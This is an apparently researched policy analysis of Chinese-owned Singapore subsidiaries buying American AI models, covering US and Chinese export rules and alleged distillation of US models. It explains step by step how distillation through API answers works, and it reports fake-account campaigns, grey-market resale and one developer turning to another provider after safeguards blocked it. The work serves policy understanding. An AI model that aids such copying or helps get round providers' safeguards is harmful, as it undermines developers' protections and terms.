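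Relations with Beijing may matter more than either aim. Tang reported that in November President Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. Refusing Chinese-owned customers everywhere would affect far more companies, including several of China's largest.

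## What Singapore and China want

A ban on selling AI to Chinese-owned customers would cover companies that Singapore has worked for years to attract. Singapore's government wants both American and Chinese companies to do business there. China's government wants its companies to expand abroad without taking sensitive Chinese technology with them. It is also wary of some of the American AI they use.

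### Why Chinese groups have Singapore subsidiaries

Chinese groups were doing business in Singapore years before American language models went on sale. Alibaba took control of the online retailer Lazada in 2016, four years before OpenAI offered its first API. A group with shoppers or advertisers in Indonesia and Thailand needs somewhere to sign contracts and employ regional staff. Ang reported that Singapore is often the first step abroad for companies of Chinese origin. Gargeshwari said that all the AI companies that bought from Bright Data, a web-data business, used Singapore as a hub, including Korean and Japanese companies.

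Chinese technology groups also set up in Singapore to hire. The country has two of the world's top dozen universities by one ranking, and the groups were offering people with AI doctorates between $150,000 and $273,000 a year to work there. A Singapore company can also find it easier to raise money, because American investors in a Chinese AI start-up have to worry about US limits on investment in Chinese technology. Some founders move their company's legal home to reassure them.

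Singapore also gives Chinese companies access to foreign technology. OpenAI blocks mainland China, and Chinese rules restrict foreign AI services there, but a Singapore subsidiary can openly buy what its parent cannot buy directly from OpenAI. Buying a service where it is lawfully sold is not evasion. Better evidence of evasion would be a subsidiary lying about who would use the model, or secretly relaying requests from engineers in Hangzhou.

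Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, uses "Singapore washing" to describe companies moving to Singapore to shed a Chinese identity. The phrase doesn't fit the July customers very well, because OpenAI knew they were Chinese-owned and had a policy for admitting such companies.

### Singapore's agreements with American developers

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has described Singapore's selling points as stability and trust, which "others would die to have". The government also put S$1 billion into AI research and infrastructure in January 2026, and it plans to open Kampong AI, an industrial park with housing for start-ups, in 2028.

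In May 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which committed more than S$300 million (about $234 million) to Singapore. The money supports OpenAI's first applied AI lab outside the United States. OpenAI plans to expand the lab to more than 200 jobs over the next few years, many for engineers who work inside customers' organisations and adapt its models to their needs. The lab is to focus on public services, finance, healthcare and digital infrastructure. OpenAI also agreed to help train software engineers and teachers, and to advise start-ups.

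Google reached an agreement with Singapore at about the same time, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI And Google Deepen Singapore AI Investment Push*. Anthropic followed in October with an office and a memorandum on technical exchanges with Singapore's AI safety institutions.

Singapore therefore welcomed both OpenAI, which sells to some Chinese-owned companies there, and Anthropic, which refuses them. There is no sign that the government asked either to change its policy. It seems to want both to be present without insisting that they serve every company registered there. This fairly modest neutrality may be the only kind available to Singapore, since it cannot make an American developer sell.

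The government also wants these developers for a domestic reason. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, has acknowledged that Singaporeans get more out of AI in their personal lives than at work, and hopes that the companies setting up in Singapore can narrow the gap. The US order on Anthropic's models in June, which also covered Singaporeans, showed how abruptly access could end.

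### Whose laws Singapore enforces

Singapore's own export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, covers arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its control lists draw on lists agreed by groups of countries. A restriction that the United States adopts alone does not automatically become Singapore law.

Two Singapore ministries issued a joint statement on 16 November 2026, hours after the US announced its rule on remote access to chips. They said they did not "condone" companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, including export controls. They promised to "act against those who flout our laws", according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Singapore thus disapproves of breaches of American law, but promises action only against companies that break its own.

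A buyer in Singapore that tells a server maker the machines will stay in one place and then sends them to China may have broken US export rules. It may also have deceived the seller, which Singapore can investigate as a separate offence. Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed, a company suspected of passing on Nvidia chips, is part of a wider investigation into possible false declarations over server purchases. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, put the value of the shipments that Megaspeed allegedly steered to Chinese companies at more than $7.5 billion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

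Singapore opened its Megaspeed investigation in February 2025, before it learned in June that BIS was also interested in the company. Singapore needed records from other countries to check what the companies had told it. Its home affairs ministry later complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI had done little to help, despite repeated requests. Teo said that Super Micro, the American server maker that Singapore believed was involved in the transactions, had also provided very little information.

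None of this would give Singapore grounds to act against the API sales. According to the available reports, OpenAI and Google knowingly sold to the subsidiaries, which broke no American law. Singapore might have grounds to act against someone who opened hundreds of accounts from Singapore under false names, because that person would have deceived the provider.

Singapore's government does not appear to have commented publicly on the July report. Neither The Next Web nor Il Sole 24 Ore carried a response from the government. Its general statements are consistent with tolerating the sales, but they date from November and are about chips.

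### Singapore's response to the November rule

The US rule named Singapore as a diversion risk, which is awkward for a government that promotes the country as trustworthy. Teo answered questions about the rule at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026), she said that Singapore, with about 6,000 American companies, took the rule of law very seriously. Ng (2026) reported in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that her government was talking to US officials about how the rule would work and how to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses.

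Singapore has a commercial reason to object to the exemption for American companies, which would put local data-centre operators at a disadvantage and create what Garekar called a "two-tier operating environment". Operators will also, in effect, have to apply an American ownership test to companies registered in Singapore. The government still has some reason to cooperate, because the US has warned that it could impose wider trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

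It is less clear whom "trusted access" is meant for. The joint statement refers both to "Singapore companies" and to legitimate companies operating there. A Tencent subsidiary with local staff and a clean record could reasonably claim to be either, but US chip rules class it as a Chinese-headquartered buyer whatever its record. Singapore can ask Washington to treat such a company more leniently, but it has not said publicly that it wants this.

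Relations had improved, at least in public, by the start of December. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on the new rules, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026). Garekar's *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (2026) noted that Singapore was still on the list of risky destinations.

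### How China treats foreign models

China's limits on foreign AI apply mainly to services offered on the mainland. Since August 2023, companies have had to get AI services screened and registered by the authorities before offering them to the public there. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that ChatGPT remained prohibited on the mainland and that regulators were publicly naming intermediaries that sold access to it. These rules do not stop all business use, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to established companies in China.

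In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned about the relay services that Chinese developers use to reach foreign models. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), the ministry was worried about leaks and unauthorised cross-border data transfers. In July, the industry ministry told users to uninstall or upgrade certain versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, which it said could send their data to a remote server without consent. The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other’s AI* described this as telling companies to drop the tool, but the ministry also gave them the option to upgrade. Alibaba went further, ordering staff to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July, after Anthropic had accused it of copying.

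Both warnings were about data security, and neither banned American models. A subsidiary with its own OpenAI contract does not need a relay service. But if it sent its parent company's files from Hangzhou to OpenAI, it would be moving data across the border in a way the security ministry might dislike.

The Chinese talks that month on restricting AI were about foreigners' access to Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. There is no sign of a plan to stop Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries from buying American models.

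In January 2026, Beijing asked some Chinese technology companies to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips and was expected to require them to buy domestic AI chips, according to a report by The Information that the Irish broadcaster RTÉ relayed. Officials could also restrict purchases of American AI models, since Chinese developers offer alternatives, but this would affect the Singapore sales only if it applied to subsidiaries abroad.

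China objects to American restrictions on its companies. In late July its commerce ministry called US accusations of distillation baseless and threats of sanctions a "double standard", according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The ministry was responding to accusations against Moonshot, not to the Singapore sales. It did not demand that American companies sell their models to Chinese ones, though it would very probably protest if Washington banned such sales.

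### The October 2026 proposals

TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry consulted AI and chip companies over the summer. On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those for models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. One stated aim was to prevent misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software without human help.

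Beijing's proposals would control the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. They would not cover access through APIs, websites, apps or other hosted software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Suppose Alibaba has an advanced model that contains restricted technology, and a bank in Singapore wants to use it. If the model stays on servers in Hangzhou and the bank sends requests through an API, the controls do not apply. If Alibaba installs the model on the bank's computers, it would probably need a licence. If Alibaba installs it in an Alibaba data centre in Singapore, it may qualify for the simplified licensing that the ministry proposed for Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad. The controls would not cover a model whose weights Alibaba had already published.

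The July sales were legal in the United States because of a similar distinction between handing over a technology and answering requests with it. China's commercial motive is also similar, since Alibaba and DeepSeek can keep winning foreign customers while the government oversees transfers of the underlying technology. If Beijing adopts the proposals, it may control exports of some closed models more tightly than Washington does, because BIS repealed its licence requirement for model weights in November.

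Public consultation closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of final rules by early December. Exporters had to register certain technology transfers from the day of the announcement.

### The sale of Manus

China's government had shown earlier in the year that a company's registration in Singapore would not determine whether the government could intervene. Manus is an AI agent from Butterfly Effect, which Xiao Hong founded in China in 2022 and which had operations in Wuhan and Beijing. Manus came out in March 2025, and a month later the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at nearly $500 million.

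By the middle of 2025, Butterfly Effect had a holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore, where it moved its headquarters from China that June. According to Zhang, it transferred 40 core engineers and laid off the rest of its 120 employees. In December it agreed to sell itself to Meta, the American owner of Facebook, for $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China.

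China's commerce ministry began a review. Zhang wrote in January 2026 that the main questions were whether the company had developed its core technology in China and whether it had followed Chinese export law when it moved that technology abroad. In April Beijing ordered the companies to unwind the deal.

Ang attributed Beijing's claim of jurisdiction to the company's continued presence in China. If that is the reason, a founder who left China more completely might still be able to sell to an American buyer. But Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer at the firm Rödl, told CNA that regulators had looked past the Singapore holding structure and focused on the technology's Chinese origin. By that reasoning, leaving China later would not help, because the company's engineers would already have written the original code there.

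### Washington and Beijing compared

Neither government consistently prefers location or ownership. Each uses the test that reaches what it wants to control.

| Rule or decision | Government | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned buyers | United States | Where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Licences to send advanced chips to Singapore | United States | Where the chips are going, with an exemption for US-owned companies |
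| Registration of public AI services | China | Whether the service is offered on the mainland |
| Order to unwind the Manus sale | China | The technology's origin, the company's remaining presence in China, or both |
| Proposed controls on AI technologies | China | Whether restricted Chinese technology leaves the country, with API access excluded |

China's Manus order makes it harder for Beijing to object in principle when Washington disregards a company's Singapore address. But the US chip rules depend on who controls a company now, whereas China's review of Manus also considered where the technology had come from. China blocked the sale to Meta even though it would have given Manus an American ultimate parent, which would have satisfied the US test.

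A Tencent subsidiary that buys API access in Singapore would fail an ownership test if Washington applied one to AI models. Beijing has shown no objection to the purchase, which involves no transfer of Chinese technology.

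## Whether access helps Chinese companies build rival models

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all train AI models, so any of them could train them on answers it buys from OpenAI or Google, although both sellers forbid this. A company could also stay within the rules and use an American model to write code for the engineers who build its own models. Most of the public evidence is about training on answers, and most of the companies accused of it had no known part in the Singapore sales.

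### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants to use a stronger model to improve its own, which is poor at repairing software. The developer first chooses prompts, perhaps 50,000 broken programs, each with a note on what it should do. The choice matters because the weaker model, which researchers call the student, learns mostly what the prompts cover.

The developer sends prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores its answers. Answers that include the reasoning are usually more useful than bare solutions, because the student model can learn how to reach the result. Leading providers therefore often hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary.

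Some of the answers will be wrong, so the developer filters them. It can run each repaired program and throw away those that still fail. Essays and business advice have no such test, so a person or another model has to judge them.

Then the training starts. The student reads a prompt and the answer so far, and gives every possible next word a probability. The training program adjusts the student's weights so that the word the teacher actually used becomes more likely. The usual measure of error for one word is −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gave it:

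p = 0.2: error = −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.61

p = 0.8: error = −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.22

The program repeats this for every word of every answer that passed the filter. A developer can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's attempts at problems, then train the student to make highly graded attempts more likely.

Distillation is not improper in itself, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, distinguishes authorised from adversarial use. It describes the technique as transferring abilities with "minimal performance loss", though experiments suggest that the loss varies widely.

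### What a student learns

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on reasoning text from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it reached only 12% to 16%. Part of the GSM8K gain may come from learning how to set out an answer, since a model that scores near zero often has problems beyond arithmetic. The small model learned less from summaries or from answers without reasoning.

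The same researchers tested how much a student model gains by favouring the most useful answers when the provider has altered its model's answers to make them harder to learn from. A student that gave the most useful answers more weight scored roughly 50% higher, in relative terms, than one that treated all answers alike. A provider will therefore overestimate its defences if it tests them only against students that treat all answers alike.

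Gains can shrink as the student model gets better. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested a method that brings the student's word probabilities closer to the teacher's, on students of four sizes (by number of weights). OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

| Student's size | Change on OlympiadBench (points) | Change on HumanEval (points) |
|---|---|---|
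| 0.6 billion | +4.30 | +3.66 |
| 1.7 billion | +2.58 | +2.44 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | +1.83 |
| 8 billion | −1.03 | +0.61 |

The larger student models still had room to improve. The 4-billion-parameter model solved only about 48% of the olympiad problems before this step, but the method did not raise its score. An API customer would also struggle to use this particular method, because providers of closed models usually share the text of an answer but little about the probabilities the model used to generate it.

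Results for agents look more useful to a company trying to copy a model. In *ActionOPD* (2026), student models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 4 and 8 billion weights, learned from a stronger model's decisions about what to do next rather than its exact wording. Their average score on four benchmarks not used in training rose by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points. They learned more from a DeepSeek model than from a weaker Qwen one, so a student evidently doesn't need a teacher from the same company or of the same design.

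Distillation can also make the student model worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that most students improved after training on a teacher's written reasoning, but on some tasks at least one performed worse than before. The benefit depended heavily on the task, and a stronger teacher did not reliably help on tasks poorly suited to distillation.

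Student models can pick up a teacher's habits as well as its skills. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students learned from agents that tended to delete things. One group of students with 8 billion weights chose deletion 35.5% of the time, up from 1.2%. At 32 billion weights, the rate rose from 6.6% to 22.8%. Anthropic, however, warns that safeguards do not carry over when another developer distils Claude. Both can be true, since a student trained on answers about software may have no examples in its training data of the teacher refusing a dangerous request.

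Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, a leading Chinese model, has about 3 trillion weights, 375 times as many as the largest student in the table. The experiments show that training on answers alone can transfer skills, but they don't measure how much a company with good engineers and a strong model of its own would gain.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used fake accounts mainly to copy Claude's skill at coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. It said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade responses and to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

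Anthropic gave an example of a prompt that looks harmless by itself, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any bank might send something similar. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all testing the same narrow ability. But ordinary businesses also send repetitive prompts, as when an online shop's software attaches the same long instructions to every customer's question, which is typical.

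Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is weaker evidence than the coordination between accounts, because many honest customers also switch to a new model on its first day.

The accusations grew over the year. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) named seven Chinese developers, including Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. The table's figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

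| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | More than 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | More than 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
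| Xiaomi | None | More than 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic.

The letter to Congress about Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges came between these two publications. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that it covered 22 April to 5 June. The September figure covers some of the same weeks, so adding the two would count many exchanges twice.

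#### How much data that is

The average account in the letter was not very busy, with about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or about 26 a day.

A programmer who works with an AI tool all day could easily make more requests than that. The later traffic was heavier, and at its peak Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. That is a lot for one person but not for a company that runs automated agents.

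Nobody could build a leading model from 28.8 million answers alone, because they contain too little text. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, they would total 28.8 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model from scratch.

Developers also train a model a second time, on far fewer but better examples, to make it reason and follow instructions. In early 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models to reason like its R1 model. The Alibaba total is 36 times that. Even if a strict filter kept one exchange in ten, the remaining 2.9 million would be more than three times DeepSeek's set.

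The number of exchanges may overstate the amount of useful material, because an agent can need dozens of them to finish one task, and together they might make a single training example. Anthropic also found that some of Alibaba's accounts had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Anthropic wrote that the transcripts had helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also wrote that its own research had found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gave no scores and did not describe the experiments. Anthropic can see what left its servers, but it knows much less about how a competitor's models would have performed without those answers.

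#### The replies

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In June it had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Its silence is weak evidence of whether an accusation is true, because a company facing possible American sanctions has reasons to stay quiet either way.

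The fullest Chinese reply came from someone outside the company, Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted him calling distillation a widely used technique and accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is widely used, but that doesn't address the fake accounts. Tian also had ties to the industry under suspicion, and Anthropic accused SenseTime itself less than three months later. China's commerce ministry similarly dismissed the American accusations against Moonshot as baseless.

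Anthropic is also an interested party, because it wants tighter export controls and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) asked Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, how the Alibaba affair would affect the sale. Ritter thought the affair could make Anthropic look strategically important, but that investors would worry more about whether competitors could copy its product. The accusation is harder to dismiss as marketing because it would not clearly help the share price.

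No outsider has published a check of the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, calls them "provider-reported allegations", though SCSP is itself concerned about copying. Verifying the counts would require access to the account records and probably to the accused companies' training data.

### Signs of an effect on Chinese models

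The strongest official claim is in the House committees' report of 20 November. One of its findings, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American companies help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

The two chairmen who issued the report are Republicans who favour tougher policy on China. Their staff consulted American frontier developers, the alleged victims, and received classified briefings. The report has a classified annex. The committees may well have seen better evidence than the public has, but outsiders can't tell how much of the finding relies on the same accusations by Anthropic and OpenAI.

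"Much" is also hard to measure. SCSP reproduced a chart based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158.

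Most of that narrowing came more than a year before Anthropic published its first counts. American companies may have missed earlier copying, and OpenAI has complained of copying since early 2025. But Chinese developers also improved their engineering, and benchmark scores can't show how much of the narrowing came from each.

Zhipu's work on hacking shows how hard it is to separate what a company learns from American models from what it develops itself. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview, according to the House report. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which was never on general sale. But it saw Zhipu try to learn hacking skills from Fable, give up because of the safeguards, and turn to another American company's top model. Zhipu might have got much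 of its model's hacking ability from that company's model or developed most of it independently.

#### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

If distillation helps Chinese companies build rival models, safeguards against it should slow them down. Reuters reported in November 2026 that this was happening. Two people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but had not done so, and one of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

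This is the most direct evidence that answers from American models had been useful to a Chinese developer, but it comes from one unnamed person. Z.ai did not immediately respond. Someone close to a late project may prefer to blame foreigners for the delay, and a model with 3 trillion weights could run late for many reasons. But depending on distillation is embarrassing for the company to admit, so it is not an obvious excuse to invent.

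Z.ai kept releasing models. On 23 November it published GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Better design can therefore make up for some of what a developer loses when it can't copy, at least for a while.

A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work too. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the story, Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond. If the account is right, one provider's defences lose much of their value when another provider's good model is easier to copy.

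Moonshot's forecast concerns chips, though it is sometimes cited alongside these delays. The company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, which would put Kimi K4 around mid-2027. The November limits on rented chips could cause that slowdown even if safeguards against distillation did not improve. Anthropic argued in February that chip access and distillation are connected, since a company also needs advanced chips to use what it copies.

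### What this means for the Singapore customers

No public evidence shows that the Singapore subsidiaries distilled an American model. The closest evidence is OpenAI's suspension of users affiliated with Alibaba, but those users may not have been from its Singapore subsidiary. Anthropic's accusations concern users posing as someone else. It found that most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one Moonshot operation appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, but this doesn't show that a Chinese-owned company registered there bought the access.

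A known customer is easier to monitor than a network of buyers using false identities, and it can lose its contract. Price is another reason to doubt that a Chinese group would use a contract in its own name to copy a model on a large scale. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market where people in China pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude. Its sellers also trade in users' conversations. A copier could get more text for its money there, without putting its name on a contract that forbids copying.

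Uren reports that some grey-market sellers charge for a leading model but secretly supply a cheaper one. A model trained on those answers would be learning from the cheaper model instead. A subsidiary that buys from OpenAI knows which model it is getting, which could make the contract worth its price for collecting a smaller set of difficult, carefully chosen examples.

Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, pointed out that bought conversations are harder to police than direct copying. The original users asked real questions, so nothing looked odd when the provider answered them, and the copying happened later, when somebody sold the record.

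A legitimate customer can end up with the same sort of record without planning to. Suppose a Chinese-owned travel company in Singapore runs a booking assistant on an American model. After a year it might hold several million real conversations, many with useful answers about changed flights and refunds. If its parent trained a Chinese model on those answers, the parent would break the provider's terms. But the provider would have seen only travellers asking about flights, so knowing the customer's name would help it very little. The value of the data would depend on the product, since conversations about refunds would help a rival frontier model less than records of agents repairing software would.

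### Help that involves no copying

Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude and also of using it to develop the internal systems on which Alibaba builds models, to create practice environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and to study new model designs. Alibaba had no right to use Claude, so Anthropic could object to all of these uses, but an approved OpenAI customer might do some of the same work openly.

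An engineer in Singapore might ask an American model why a program keeps crashing. If the program distributes a training job across 2,000 chips, the answer helps build a rival model, even though no model will ever be trained on that answer. OpenAI's newer policies restrict using its models and their output to train substitutes. Whether that covers fixing training software depends on the contract's wording, and a provider would often be unable to tell such software from a harmless program, such as one that tracks parcels.

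Zhipu's alleged use of Claude to mark other models' answers and sort training data is closer to copying. A mark contains much less text than a worked solution, but it still passes on the stronger model's judgement about what is good.

A customer can also learn from its own users. The questions travellers type into a booking assistant show a developer what people want from an assistant and where the current one fails. A ban on training with the American model's answers would not cover these questions, though privacy law might. The subsidiary can also run them through its parent's model and compare its answers with the American model's.

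Lawful use of an American model helps a Chinese group only to the extent that the model is better than what the group would otherwise use. Suppose 200 engineers at the group work on its models, and an American coding model saves them 10% of their time, which is equivalent to adding about 20 engineers. If the group's own model would have saved them 8%, the American one adds the equivalent of only four. These figures are invented, but they show why the gain could be modest for a company with a good coding model and larger for one without.

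Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba have not disclosed whether the people who use the American models also work on the companies' own models. If they do, a rule that bans only distillation would not stop them from asking OpenAI's model for help with an experiment.

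## What cutting off access would cost and whom it would help

Supporters of a cut-off expect it to deny Chinese companies tools that they cannot match. Opponents expect those companies to use Chinese models instead, and customers in other countries to start doubting that American suppliers are reliable. Both could happen at once. An engineer at Tencent might lose access to a better model while a bank in Jakarta decides not to depend on an American one.

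### How far behind the alternatives are

A refused customer can always turn to an open-weight model, so these models are a reasonable guide to what would replace the American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with closed models on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

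The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew daily because nobody published a better open-weight model. The lag in days also doesn't measure the difference in ability. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi. Kimi beat Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, by just 14 points, although Ergo was 84 days further behind.

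Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in early 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, while DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to Gordon. These figures come from different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap shrank from eight months to three during the year. The gap also depends on the kind of work. In October it was six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

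Because Anthropic already refuses to serve the Singapore customers, the relevant comparison is with OpenAI and Google. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. At that point, a ban on OpenAI's and Google's models would have left the groups with a model that scored slightly higher. OpenAI has since released newer models.

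The groups' own behaviour suggests that such scores leave something out. In November, ByteDance was negotiating to spend about $500 million more with Microsoft, mainly on OpenAI's models, even though it trains its own models and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro had been free to download for two weeks. ByteDance presumably finds the American models better for some of its work. It may also want the computing power that comes with them, now that chips are harder to rent. A ban on API access would deprive Chinese companies of some of that computing power as well as the models.

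### The difference in price

Chinese models are drastically cheaper to use, according to a Mozilla report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The saving depends heavily on which models one compares. The table uses prices that Gordon reported for June and Willison for October. The last column is the bill for a fairly busy service that generates 200 million tokens a month, excluding the charge for the text customers send in.

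| Model | Developer | Price per million tokens of output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (June) | DeepSeek | $3.48 | $696 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Anthropic | $50 | $10,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Moonshot | $10 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (October) | OpenAI | $10 | $2,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October) | Anthropic | $20 | $4,000 |

The 14-fold difference in June prices is between a weaker Chinese model and the most capable American one. In October, Moonshot charged the same for its best Kimi model as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer that switched from Sol to Kimi would save money only if Kimi used fewer tokens for the same job or the customer could run the weights itself for less.

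### What a gap of a few months means in daily work

A Chinese-owned shop that uses an American model to answer questions about late parcels would lose very little. Models could do that work well long before 2026, so a replacement that matches the best models of last September would be more than good enough. The shop would have to rewrite its instructions and test the replacement, but this would be a temporary nuisance. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that open models would take a growing share of such repetitive work anyway.

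The gap matters more when a model has to complete a long job without supervision. Suppose an agent repairs software in 20 steps, and one mistake ruins the result. One model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If one model finishes 82% of its jobs and a cheaper one finishes 67%, the cheaper one fails about 150 more times over 1,000 jobs. If fixing each failure takes $30 worth of an engineer's time, those extra failures cost about $4,500. At 50,000 tokens a job, paying $10 per million tokens instead of $20 saves only $500. The reliability figures are invented, but they show why a company might pay double for a model that looks barely better on a benchmark.

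Interconnects AI describes a similar division in the market. Many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but costs fall sharply once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models make new and more valuable tasks possible. A Chinese group that was permanently cut off would therefore get each new ability some months late, and the delay would start again at every major release.

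Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent would probably try their own models first. In Epoch AI's spring data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150, close to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (152) and well below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (158). If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary switched to Qwen, the money it spends on AI would stay within the group, and Qwen's developers would gain a demanding customer that could tell them where the model failed. The subsidiary would have a worse tool for a while, and Alibaba would have more reason to improve Qwen.

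### How customers reacted in June

The restrictions that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable away from every user in June gave foreign customers reason to doubt American supply. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that developers and businesses around the world were reassessing their dependence on American technology. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Gordon that the order would "push scale for Chinese open-source models". Shah also expected some countries, especially in the Middle East, to try building their own models.

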